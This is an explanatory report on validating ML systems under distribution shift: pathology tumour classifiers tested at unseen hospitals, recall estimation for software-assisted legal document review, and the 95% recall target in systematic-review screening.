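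*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) turned a public collection of such slides, Camelyon17, into a test of whether a system works at a hospital it has never seen. The collection has 1,000 slides from five Dutch hospitals, but pathologists had outlined the tumours on only 50 of them, ten from each hospital. Koh and colleagues cut these 50 slides into about 450,000 small square patches. A patch counts as tumour if even one pixel of its central square lies inside a pathologist's outline. That square is about 30 micrometres across, the width of a few cells, so the labels at a tumour's edge depend on exactly where the pathologist drew the outline. Half the patches count as tumour, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

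Three of the hospitals supply the training data. Researchers use data from a fourth, the validation hospital, to choose between versions of a model, and they compute the final score on data from the fifth, the test hospital. Koh and colleagues picked the test hospital because its patches looked the most distinctive.

### The drop at a new hospital

Koh and colleagues trained a standard neural network ten times, changing only the random choices made during training. In 2026, *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* repeated the exercise with nearly the same training procedure. The paper is mainly about a statistical method, and the training provided a model to test it on.

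| Source of the patches | Accuracy in WILDS (standard deviation over ten runs) | Accuracy in the 2026 repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 93.2% (5.2) | 96.6% |
| Validation hospital | 84.9% (3.1) | 78.7% |
| Test hospital | 70.3% (6.4) | 67.3% |

To check whether the test hospital's patches were just harder to classify, Koh and colleagues moved one of its ten slides into the training set and tested on the other nine. Accuracy on those nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the drop came from the model's unfamiliarity with the hospital. Three training methods designed for distribution shift did no better than ordinary training, scoring between 59.5% and 68.4% at the test hospital.

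The variation between runs is itself a problem. Some runs did well at every hospital, but no one could reliably identify them from the training or validation data. A developer who trained the model once could have been lucky or unlucky by ten points without knowing it.

### Why a random test split hides the problem

Developers usually set aside a random share of the data for testing. Here, that would put patches from the same hospitals, and even the same slides, in both the training and test sets. Each patch is 96 pixels wide and starts 32 pixels from the next, so neighbouring patches can share two-thirds of their area. A larger random test set would not help, because it would reduce only sampling error. With the test hospital's 85,054 patches, that error would be just ±0.3 points if the patches were independent, while accuracy fell 23 points between the training hospitals and the test hospital.

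A random split can also give a high score to a system that recognises the hospital instead of the disease. *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) describes this risk when one institution contributes mostly malignant cases and another mostly benign ones. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patches from hospital A show tumour, but only 100 of 1,000 from hospital B. A program that labels every patch from A as tumour and every patch from B as normal is right on 90% of them. A random test split would give about the same figure, because it contains the same mix of hospitals. At a third hospital with equal numbers of tumour and normal patches, the program would do no better than chance.

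This shortcut cannot explain the WILDS result, since each hospital there has as many normal patches as tumour patches, so the hospital does not predict the label. More likely, the network learned what tumour looks like in the colours of three laboratories, and those features changed with the stain. Balancing the labels within each hospital therefore removes the shortcut but does not prevent failures caused by a change of stain.

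Holding out whole hospitals exposes both. Every slide from the test hospital has to stay out of training, and developers should tune their settings on slides from a different hospital, or they will gradually fit the system to the test. One held-out hospital isn't enough, given that the two in WILDS differed by 15 points. With five hospitals, researchers can hold out each in turn, repeat the training several times, and report the results for every hospital separately. They can also simulate additional laboratories by altering the stain in existing images towards measured targets, as Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) propose in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation*. This helps explain failures, because researchers can trace a change in performance to a particular property of the stain, but it doesn't test the system on a new scanner or new patients.

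### Accuracy on familiar data as a guide

Accuracy on familiar data is often a better guide to accuracy on new data than Camelyon17 suggests. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models on several tasks and plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. The points often fell close to a straight line. Models usually lost accuracy on the new data, but by a predictable amount, and those that did better on familiar data also did better on new data. For 162 models that classified land use in satellite images and were tested on images from later years, the line explained 98% of the variation. For 219 models tested on a remade version of ImageNet, a popular collection of labelled photographs, it explained more than 99%.

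The lines are straight only after a rescaling that stretches the axes near 0% and 100%. Miller and colleagues offer a simplified theory in which two classes of data each form a cloud of points. If the shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their spread by γ, then approximately

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With α/γ = 0.7, a model with an old accuracy of 95% falls to about 87.5%, and one with 99% falls to about 94.8%. Somebody still has to label some of the new data to learn the slope. Once the line is known, though, it predicts how other models will do, and choosing the model with the best old accuracy is a sound policy.

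This policy fails on Camelyon17. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the test hospital, and averaging each model over ten runs did not remove the variation. Randomly altering the training images, a common way to make models less sensitive to appearance, reduced the variation considerably.

One possible reason is that the theory assumes the spread of the data grows or shrinks equally in every direction. When Miller and colleagues added noise to small photographs, the line explained 93% of the variation between models if the noise had the same pattern of variation as the photographs, but only 44% if it didn't. A new stain probably changes some colours and textures far more than others, which would break the assumption. Miller and colleagues also suspect that the similarity of patches from the same slide plays a part. Whatever the cause,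 a developer can't tell whether models will follow the line at a new hospital without labels from that hospital.

### Large pathology models and hospital signatures

The network that scored 70% learned from the WILDS patches alone. Developers now usually start from a pathology foundation model, a much larger network that has already learned general visual features from a vast number of tissue images. The foundation model converts a patch into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and a small classifier trained on labelled patches uses the embedding to decide whether the patch contains tumour.

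These models have largely overcome the original Camelyon17 problem. Koyun (2026), in *PRISM*, trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of eight models, using one Camelyon17 hospital at a time and testing at each of the other four. The average AUC (the chance that a tumour patch scores higher than a normal one) across the 20 pairs of hospitals ranged from 0.885 for CLIP, a general image model included for comparison, to 0.996 for the pathology model Virchow2. However, AUC can stay high when accuracy falls. If a darker stain raised every patch's score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but a threshold set at the old hospital would flag too many normal patches.

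Yet the embeddings still contain a great deal of information about the hospital. de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten models on 2,000 patches covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each patch, they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings and calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

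The index divides the number of a patch's 50 neighbours that share its cancer type by the number that share its centre. If 30 share the cancer type and 40 share the centre, the index is 0.75. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier using its embeddings identified the centre correctly for 99.3% of patches but the cancer type for 83%.

The signatures also affected the errors. De Jong and colleagues classified each patch by the most common cancer type among its nearest neighbours, then examined the neighbours that led to wrong answers. If the centre had no influence, 20% of these neighbours would have come from the same centre as the misclassified patch. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest ones did.

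A larger benchmark, PathoROB, followed later in 2025 with 20 models, 34 medical centres and around 100,000 patches. According to BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute that helped develop it, classifiers could identify the hospital from the embeddings with 88% to 98% accuracy. In one case, a model confidently labelled a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital associated with healthy tissue. The benchmark uses a later version of the robustness index, capped at 1, and *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports scores of 0.463 to 0.877 for the models. Models trained on more data tended to score higher (correlation 0.69). Standardising the colours and correcting the embeddings afterwards reduced the losses across hospitals but did not eliminate them.

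Making the networks bigger seems to help less. Yajnik, Asif and Minhas (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle*, tested twelve pathology models on eleven kinds of realistic image change and found that mid-sized models held up at least as well as larger ones. Further training aimed at the signatures is more promising. In *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026), such training raised the PathoROB index of every model tested by between 0.048 and 0.366, bringing the scores towards about 0.9. The embeddings became worse at separating types of tissue, but the loss was comparatively small.

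The embeddings in Koyun's tests worked well despite containing so much hospital information. A classifier is unlikely to use that information unless it helps to predict the training labels, and Koyun's data had equal numbers of tumour and normal patches at every hospital. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) trained whole-slide classifiers on data with varying degrees of correlation between hospital and diagnosis. Most became steadily less accurate as the correlation rose, but two models that had learned from text as well as images, CONCH and KEEP, were largely unaffected on breast cancer slides. Real collections are rarely balanced, since some hospitals specialise in difficult cases, so a high score on Camelyon17 doesn't show whether a system would use the hospital as a shortcut.

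Developers can also train the classifier to be less sensitive to technical differences, such as those between scanners. *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology* (2026) penalised this sensitivity during training, using 27,042 slides from 6,155 patients, and the classifiers became more robust and more accurate.

### Flagging unusual slides and abstaining

A hospital that installs one of these systems has plenty of its own slides but usually no tumour outlines on them. One precaution that needs no new labels is to flag inputs that look unlike the training data, as the program that scores school essays in Texas does when it sends unusual essays to human scorers. Software can flag a patch if its embedding is farther from the nearest training patches than the embeddings of 99% of patches from familiar hospitals are. *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection for Pathology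 Whole-Slide Images* (2026) proposes a way to flag whole slides.

Unusual inputs are not always misclassified. Because embeddings cluster by hospital, a detector of this kind could flag nearly everything from a new hospital, including patches that the system classifies correctly. It could also fail to flag a rare tumour that resembles normal tissue. Flags are probably most useful for warning of a change that affects a whole batch of slides, such as a new scanner or a different stain.

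Another precaution is to let the system abstain when its confidence is low and send those items to a pathologist. Coverage is the share of items that the system answers itself. Suppose a system has read 1,000 patches, and its confidence in each answer is at least 50%:

| System answers if its confidence is at least | Coverage | Errors among its answers | Accuracy of its answers | Patches sent to a pathologist |
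|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 108 | 89.2% | 0 |
| 60% | 92% | 72 | 92.2% | 80 |
| 80% | 80% | 36 | 95.5% | 200 |
| 95% | 60% | 12 | 98.0% | 400 |

The first 80 referrals remove 36 errors, about one for every two patches the pathologist reads. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% sends the pathologist another 200 patches but removes only 24 more errors, about one for every eight patches. Assuming the pathologist reads them correctly, the higher threshold is worthwhile only if preventing one error justifies about eight extra readings.

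The table also relies on confidence meaning the same thing at the new hospital. A system is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the patches it gives a 90% probability of tumour do show tumour. Koyun measured the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies. Across the 20 hospital pairs, training on more labels from the old hospital usually narrowed the gap at the new one. It widened the gap in only 10 of the 160 combinations of model and hospital pair, and eight of those involved CLIP, the weakest model.

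The result reversed when the classifiers moved to a different diagnostic task. AUCs were near chance (0.5), and more training labels widened the gap in 28 of 32 combinations. A GigaPath classifier trained to distinguish types of colon polyp and tested on lymph-node tumours had an AUC of 0.49, and its probabilities were off by an average of 46 percentage points. Rescaling the probabilities with labels from the original task increased the error more often than not. This is an extreme change, since no hospital would use a polyp classifier to look for breast cancer. Still, it suggests that confidence is least reliable when a classifier has stopped working, which is when abstention is most needed.

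Balanced test data are half tumour and half normal, but the share of tumour on real slides ranges from almost nothing to most of the tissue. A probability that is accurate on the balanced data will therefore be too high on a slide that is nearly all normal.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a list of possible answers, built so that the list contains the correct one at a chosen rate. Suppose a hospital wants lists that include the correct label 90% of the time and has 99 labelled patches for calibration. For each patch, it calculates a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the system gave to the correct label. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.6, the list for a new patch includes every label with a probability of at least 0.4. A patch with a 97% probability of tumour gets the list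 "tumour", while a patch with a 55% probability of tumour gets "tumour or normal" and goes to a pathologist.

The method works even if the system's probabilities are badly calibrated. If the new patch comes from the same source as the 99, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability, its score is equally likely to fall at any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. The 90% is an average over all patches, though. If normal and tumour patches are equally common, the chance could be 99% for normal patches and 81% for tumours.

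The assumption can fail at a new hospital. If the unfamiliar stain makes the system less sure of correct answers, so that a quarter of the new patches have scores above 0.6, the lists will contain the right label only 75% of the time, and the method will give no warning. Stutz's lists of skin diagnoses fell short of their target because voted labels misrepresented the experts' opinions, and a change of hospital can cause the same failure even when the labels are perfect. Recalibrating on labelled patches from the new hospital solves the problem, but the method then needs new labels. The patches should also come from many slides, since 99 patches from one slide mostly show how the system handles that slide.

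### Estimating accuracy without labels

A hospital could try to estimate the system's overall accuracy on its own unlabelled slides. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, do this with a threshold on the system's confidence. On labelled data from the old hospitals, they choose the threshold so that the share of patches above it equals the system's accuracy. If the system is 95% accurate there, and 95% of patches have a confidence above 0.7, the threshold is 0.7. If 82% of patches at the new hospital exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 82%. In tests on several kinds of distribution shift, some using data sets from WILDS, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

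No such method can work for every shift. Imagine that 200 of 1,000 patches at a new hospital are unusually dark and the system calls all of them tumour. It is right on 760 of the other 800. Its overall accuracy is 96% if the dark patches are tumours, but 76% if they are normal tissue with a stronger stain. The images, answers and confidence are identical in both cases, so any calculation that uses only these must give the same estimate, which will be wrong by at least ten points in one of them. To do better, a method has to assume something about the shift that rules out one of the cases. Garg and colleagues' method assumes that the share of confident answers falls by the same amount as accuracy. It would miss confident mistakes, like the malignant patch that a model called normal because of the hospital it came from.

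The only general way to check how well the system works at a new hospital is to label some of that hospital's slides. If a pathologist labels 400 randomly chosen patches and the system matches 90% of the labels, the sampling error is about ±3 points, or somewhat more because the system tends to get patches from the same slide right or wrong together. Labelling these patches takes much less work than outlining every tumour on 50 slides, and it would easily have revealed a fall from 93% to 70%.

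## Finding relevant documents in lawsuits

In American civil lawsuits, each side can demand documents from the other before trial. A party that receives a request must search its emails and files and hand over whatever is relevant to the request, except privileged material such as legal advice. Its lawyer signs the response to certify that it was made after a "reasonable inquiry". The federal rules treat an incomplete response as a failure to respond, but they limit the search to what is proportionate, given its cost and the importance of the case.

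A lawyer can judge whether any one document is relevant, but few clients can afford to have a lawyer read them all. In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al* (Peck, 2012), a sex discrimination case, the defendant had about three million electronic documents to search. It estimated the cost of review at $5 a document, so reading them all would have cost about $15 million.

### How software ranks the documents

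The usual alternative is software that learns from lawyers' decisions, known as technology-assisted review or predictive coding. Lawyers who know the case read a few thousand documents and label each one as relevant or not. The software identifies the words and other features that separate the two groups, then ranks every other document by how likely it is to be relevant. Lawyers read these documents in order, starting with the highest ranked. In a common version called continuous active learning, the software also learns from each new decision and re-ranks the unread documents. The lawyers stop when they are finding few relevant documents (choosing that point well is a problem in itself), leaving the rest unread.

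In the case before Peck, senior lawyers labelled a random sample of 2,399 documents and thousands more that keyword searches had found. The software then scored each document in the collection from 0 to 100. The defendant proposed seven further rounds of at least 500 documents each, to see whether the software was still finding new relevant documents. It also proposed a final check of 2,399 documents drawn at random from those the software had rejected.

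Recall matters most because the other side can't see which relevant documents were left out, and one of them could decide the case. If an irrelevant document is handed over, the other side just wastes a minute reading it. Low precision does make review more expensive. Handing over a privileged document can do real damage, so lawyers usually check for privilege separately.

High precision can also make a search look better than it is. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) describes a 1985 experiment by Blair and Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals ran keyword searches on 51 questions about a train accident. They searched until they believed they had at least 75% of the relevant documents, but on average they had 20%. Their precision was 79%, so most of what they read was relevant, but precision does not measure how many relevant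 documents a search misses.

### Estimating what was left behind

Suppose a company has a million documents. Its lawyers have read the 12,000 that the software ranked highest and found 8,000 relevant ones. To estimate how many they missed, they read a random sample of 1,500 from the remaining 988,000 and find three relevant ones. Lawyers call the random sample an elusion sample.

Three in 1,500 is 0.2%, and 0.2% of 988,000 is about 2,000 documents. The estimated recall is therefore 8,000 / (8,000 + 2,000), or 80%. But a sample could easily contain three relevant documents if the true share were a good deal lower or higher than 0.2%:

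| | Relevant share of the unread documents | Documents missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower end of the 95% interval | 0.04% | 400 | 95% |
| Best estimate | 0.20% | 2,000 | 80% |
| Upper end of the 95% interval | 0.58% | 5,800 | 58% |

If the true share were 0.04%, a sample this size would contain three or more relevant documents only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.58%, the sample would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. So the lawyers may have found nearly all of the relevant documents or only slightly more than half.

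People often say a sample of 1,500 has a margin of error of ±2.5 points. That margin applies to the share of unread documents that are relevant, and 2.5% of 988,000 documents is almost 25,000, three times as many as the lawyers have found. Grossman and Cormack (2021) complain in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* that vendors and commentators quote such margins as if they applied to recall, when the margin for recall is several times larger.

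The uncertainty depends on the number of relevant documents in the sample, so reducing it takes a lot of reading. To know recall to within about ±5 points, the lawyers would need some 39 relevant documents in the sample, which means reading about 19,000 documents, more than they read to find the 8,000. Even a sample with no relevant documents would only have shown that recall was above about 77%. By contrast, the 400 labelled patches are enough to reveal a failing tumour detector because half of them are tumour.

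### How far reviewers disagree, and why

These calculations assume that a lawyer who reads a document knows whether it is relevant. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) collects evidence that reviewers often disagree. It measures agreement by overlap, the number of documents that two reviewers both call relevant divided by the number that at least one of them does. In a study by Ellen Voorhees, overlap among professional searchers was between 42% and 49%.

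Lawyers often disagree about which documents are relevant. Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot had two professional teams review 5,000 documents from the merger of the phone companies Verizon and MCI. The teams agreed on 70% of the documents, but mostly because both rejected them. Of the documents that at least one team marked relevant, both teams marked only 28%. By the same measure, each team's overlap with the set originally given to the government was about 16%.

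With disagreement on this scale, a reviewer's score depends heavily on whose labels serve as the reference. One of the teams had a recall of 77% and a precision of 61% when a senior lawyer settled the two teams' disagreements. Against the original set, the same team's recall was 49% and its precision 20%. (The first reference flattered both teams, since it counted anything they agreed on as correct.)

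Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, argue that most disagreement between reviewers is plain error. Some lawyers and researchers had concluded instead that relevance is a matter of opinion, so that no set of labels can be the right one to measure against. Grossman and Cormack first show that disagreement alone isn't evidence that a question is a matter of opinion. Eleven specialists, most of them lawyers or judges, looked at 25 drawings of the letter T and picked out those that were taller than wide, without using a ruler. Their answers varied about as much as document reviewers' do, and their accuracy ranged from 48% to 96%, although a ruler would have settled every case.

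The main evidence comes from the 2009 Legal Track of TREC, a series of search technology tests run by a US government institute. Teams searched Enron emails for documents matching mock legal requests. Law students and contract lawyers labelled about 49,000 documents across seven requests. Teams could appeal any label, and senior lawyers, one for each request, overturned 89% of the 2,976 labels appealed.

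Grossman and Cormack re-read a sample of these overturned labels. They judged the senior lawyer clearly right in almost 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%, and found about 5% open to reasonable argument. They had expected most of the documents to be borderline.

Neither Grossman nor Cormack was a neutral judge, as they acknowledge. Grossman had been the senior lawyer for one of the requests, and Cormack's team had taken part. When she reconsidered ten of her rulings that he had questioned, without seeing any previous labels, she repeated only five. The sample also left out documents that nobody appealed, and teams may have been more willing to appeal obvious mistakes than borderline decisions.

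Whether a reviewer has made an error can also depend on how the request is defined. In their 2011 study, Grossman and Cormack sorted 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had overlooked. About 65% were relevant on any reasonable reading. For example, a reviewer handling a request about destroying documents rejected an email whose writer planned to spend the morning shredding. Only 4% were arguable. The other 31% were relevant because of how the senior lawyer had defined the request. One senior lawyer, for instance, decided that automatic warnings about full mailboxes concerned the destruction of documents because they ask people to delete messages.

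A lawyer has to choose where to draw the line between relevant and irrelevant documents, much as a factory has to choose how long a scratch must be to count as a defect. Most disagreements after that are mistakes in applying the choice. At TREC the person choosing had no stake in the outcome, but in a real lawsuit it is usually a lawyer for the side that would rather hand over fewer documents.

### Comparing software with manual review

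The 2011 study used the same TREC data to test the common belief that having people read every document is the most reliable method. Grossman and Cormack compared the human reviewers with two teams that used software, one from the company H5 and one from the University of Waterloo, where Cormack worked. Waterloo's system had started as a spam filter. They used the first labels, as corrected on appeal, as the reference.

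| Request | Software-assisted recall | Software-assisted precision | Manual recall | Manual precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 77.8% | 91.2% | 75.6% | 5.0% |
| Deals under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 88.4% | 79.9% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 69.2% | 25.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 84.4% | 36.9% | 25.5% |
| Football and gambling | 76.1% | 90.7% | 79.0% | 89.0% |
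| Average | 76.7% | 84.7% | 59.3% | 31.7% |

The gap in average precision was far too large to be chance, but the gap in average recall was not statistically significant. The software-assisted teams read only 1.9% of the collection on average. Nobody read all 836,165 documents by hand, so the manual figures are projections from a sample of about 7,000 for each request. That sample had a higher proportion of relevant documents than the whole collection, which probably helped the reviewers, since people tend to miss things they seldom see.

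The software-assisted reviews still involved a lot of human judgement. At Waterloo, a person looked at every document before the team submitted it. Grossman and Cormack also picked these two teams out of eleven because those teams seemed the most likely to beat manual review. The study therefore shows that skilled people using good software can do at least as well as people reading everything, but it doesn't show that a typical product will. In their 2020 chapter, Grossman and Cormack say that most software-assisted methods at TREC did worse.

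An average recall of 77% is better than it sounds, because even human experts would fall well short of 100%. If one expert labelled a whole collection and a second expert's independent labels served as the reference, the first would score only about 65% on both recall and precision, according to Grossman and Cormack's 2021 article. A majority vote of three experts might reach 75%. Some documents that a search appears to have missed were wrongly labelled relevant in the reference.

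Cormack and Grossman (2017), in *Navigating Imprecision in Relevance Assessments on the Road to Total Recall*, treat a human label as fallible evidence of relevance, as Dawid and Skene did with doctors' ratings. Their main example is a collection of 401,960 emails that a senior state archivist named Roger had reviewed. Blind adjudication afterwards suggested that, with software assistance, Roger could have achieved the same recall and better precision while reading substantially fewer messages.

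### Checking without knowing the earlier decision

Reviewers' errors also affect the elusion sample. In the example above, the estimate depends on a lawyer spotting three relevant documents among 1,500. If the lawyer overlooks one of them, estimated recall rises from 80% to 86%. If the lawyer spots all three but also marks 1% of the irrelevant documents as relevant, the count rises to about 18 and estimated recall falls to 40%.

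In practice the first kind of error is the bigger worry, because the lawyer usually knows every document in the sample comes from the reject pile. Someone who expects to find nothing reads less carefully and marks doubtful documents "not relevant". The lawyer's side also has reason to want a high recall figure, since a low one means more reading. Grossman and Cormack compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from people who knew the answer. They argue that no one can put a limit on the resulting error.

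An elusion sample also leaves out the documents that people read and wrongly rejected. In the example, the lawyers rejected 4,000 of the 12,000 documents they read. If 15% of the rejected documents were relevant, and 10% of the 8,000 accepted documents were not, recall would be 74% instead of 80%. No sample of the unread documents could reveal this difference.

The difference can be much larger in real cases. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, by a consultant who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, cites a 2024 comparison in which elusion samples overstated recall by 16 to 36 percentage points. In one instance, they gave a recall of 94% instead of 65%. It also describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which a sample of the documents discarded by the software contained nothing relevant, implying a recall of 100%. An expert then read a random sample of the whole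 collection without knowing the earlier decisions, and this gave a recall of 64%. The software had passed the missing documents to human reviewers, who rejected them.

The remedy is to sample the accepted, rejected and unread documents without telling the reviewer which group each came from. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) presents two designs that mix these documents into the ordinary review, so that reviewers can't treat them differently. Because the blind judgements are independent of both the software and ordinary human review, they can also be used to compare the software's recall with what people would have achieved by reading everything. Cormack and colleagues applied the designs in litigation over the accounts of a large insurance company that had collapsed.

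A blind reader isn't influenced by earlier decisions but can still make ordinary mistakes. The reader should therefore know the case well, and a second reading of the doubtful documents would help. Even experienced reviewers' work should be checked. Harbison, Grossman and colleagues found several odd patterns in how trained barristers reviewed documents for an Irish case (*Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project*).

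### What courts accept as good enough

No American rule sets a minimum recall. Lawyers often aim for about 75% to 80%, which is roughly what good methods can achieve. Blair and Maron's searchers aimed for 75% in 1985, the two TREC teams averaged 77%, and Grossman and Cormack's 2021 article reports that certain methods can achieve 70% to 80%. Nobody seems to have derived the figure from the harm a missing document causes. People who use similar software to find medical studies commonly aim for 95%.

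Courts ask whether the search was reasonable and proportionate. Peck's 2012 opinion was the first to approve software-assisted review. Both sides had accepted the software in principle but disagreed about how to use it. The defendant wanted to review and hand over only the 40,000 highest-ranked documents, at a cost of $200,000. Peck refused to fix a cutoff before anyone knew what the lower-ranked documents contained, because proportionality "requires consideration of results as well as costs". In his view, the search didn't have to be perfect, but it had to be significantly better than the alternatives and cost much less.

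Three years later, Peck (2015), in *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, called it settled law that a party may use such software if it wants to. Peck warned against holding software to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review, since parties would then avoid it for fear of spending more on legal arguments than they saved. He suggested estimating recall at the end, looking for gaps in what the other side received, and sampling the rejected documents, but he set no figure that a search had to reach.

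A flexible standard makes sense because the right place to stop depends on the case. In the example with a million documents, reading unread documents at random would cost about $2,500 for each relevant one found (500 documents at $5 each). Reading further down the ranking is cheaper. If the next 10,000 documents contained 500 relevant ones, each would cost $100 to find, which may be trivial in a large antitrust case but excessive in a dispute over one person's wages. As with referring patients to an eye specialist, the decision depends on how serious each kind of error is, and a recall of 80% gives little information about that.

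The standard is weak because a high reported recall may cover only one stage of the search. Companies often use keywords to shrink the collection, then software to rank what remains, then people to make the final decisions. If these stages have recalls of 70%, 80% and 75%, the whole process finds 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, of the relevant documents, but the side that ran the search might still report 80%. In a case about hip implants, the judge thought the search had missed a "comparatively modest number" of documents, but Grossman and Cormack point out that the keywords alone had kept only about 60% of the relevant ones.

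Some judges have looked more closely at how parties measure recall. In 2025, a judge hearing lawsuits over insulin prices rejected a defendant's plan to rely on an elusion sample and required it to sample the full collection, including documents that people had already reviewed. ACEDS reports a similar order in litigation against Uber.

The 2026 ruling in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, a case in which subscribers accused LinkedIn of running a monopoly, shows how much still depends on what the parties agree beforehand. LinkedIn narrowed its files with 25 keyword searches, then used Relativity aiR, a tool based on a large language model, to decide which of 204,444 documents were relevant. The tool follows written instructions and needs no labelled examples. People checked samples of its decisions. DLA Piper's *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (2026) calls the ruling the first federal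 decision to accept generative AI for final decisions on relevance. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* notes that the plaintiffs never challenged that use. The ruling does not bind other courts.

The plaintiffs asked for the tool's error rate and an estimate of how many relevant documents it had rejected. *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) explains that the judge refused because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. LinkedIn had also complied with the parties' existing agreement, which required it only to disclose that it was using such software.

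The plaintiffs need evidence of missing documents to obtain the error rates, but only LinkedIn has the documents needed to measure those rates. A recipient can sometimes find other signs of a gap, such as an email that mentions an attachment nobody handed over. Disclosure is easier to negotiate before the search begins. In another case, *James v. Cerebras Systems*, the parties agreed in advance to share the instructions given to the AI, the validation calculations and the elusion rates, according to Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026).

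## Screening studies for systematic reviews and the 95% recall target

Courts have set no minimum recall, but medical researchers who use similar software usually aim for 95%. They use it for systematic reviews, which gather all the research on a question, such as whether a drug works, and often pool the results. A review starts with a deliberately broad search of databases of published papers. According to *Semi-automated screening of biomedical citations for systematic reviews* (2010), reviewers typically screen the titles and abstracts of 2,000 to 5,000 papers, read 200 to 500 of the papers in full, and keep a few dozen at most.

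Two people usually read each abstract separately. A paper goes on to full reading if either of them selects it. *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews* (Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate of 0.9 minutes per abstract. At that rate, two readers need a combined 150 hours to screen 5,000 abstracts.

Software can shorten screening by learning from the reviewers' decisions and ranking the unread abstracts, as it does with lawyers' documents. Ranking lets reviewers find most of the relevant studies early, but it saves little reading unless they stop before the end of the list.

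### Where the target came from

Cohen, Hersh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing workload in systematic review preparation using automated citation classification*, tested a classifier on 15 finished reviews of drug classes. They scored it by "work saved over sampling at 95% recall". Suppose a search returns 3,000 records, of which 100 are relevant, and the ranking puts 95 of the 100 among the first 1,000. Reviewers who stopped there would leave 2,000 records, or 67%, unread. Reading in random order would also give a recall of about 95% after 95% of the records, leaving 5% unread. The work saved over sampling is the difference, 62%:

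work saved = (unread records / all records) − (1 − recall)

The classifier saved work on 11 of the 15 topics, and for three of those it saved at least half of the work. Scores from different reviews are hard to compare, because the best possible score depends on the share of records that are relevant. A perfect ranking saves about 90% of the work if 5% of the records are relevant, but less than half if 50% are.

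Later work soon treated 95% recall as a requirement. In *A new algorithm for reducing the workload of experts* (2010), Matwin, Kouznetsov and colleagues tested another classifier on the same 15 reviews and called 95% a level "that must be achieved", although they also described the goal of abstract screening as finding 100% of the relevant papers. *Open Source Software for Efficient and Transparent Reviews* (2020) reports that the screening tool ASReview saved an average of 83% of the work at 95% recall, and notes that some researchers need every study. *Auxiliary uncertainty signals for LLM-assisted systematic review screening* (August 2026) still uses work saved at 95% recall to evaluate language models on eight of Cohen's reviews.

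Few papers explain why the target is 95%. *FAST²* (Yu and Menzies, 2017) gives two reasons: no method can guarantee 100% recall unless people read everything, and 95% is usually considered acceptable in evidence-based medicine. The first reason would support 90% or 99% equally well. For the second, the paper cites earlier work on screening software, including Cohen's paper, so the convention is justified largely by its previous use.

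*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* (2025) gives a stronger reason: software with 95% recall performs about as well as human reviewers.

### How many studies human readers miss

*Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* summarises the best direct comparison of single readers and pairs, a randomised trial by Gartlehner and colleagues. Single readers found 86.6% of the relevant studies (95% interval 80.6% to 91.2%), and pairs found 97.5% (95.1% to 98.8%). A 95% target is therefore well above what one reader achieves, but it allows twice as many misses as a pair makes.

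Individual readers vary widely in how many studies they miss. *Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* collected earlier comparisons in which single readers missed a median of 5% of studies, ranging from none to 58% (11 of 19, missed by a less experienced reader). Trained volunteers from Cochrane, the largest producer of medical systematic reviews, found 109 of 123 eligible studies (89%) in a search of 10,198 records for *Cognitive bias modification for social anxiety*.

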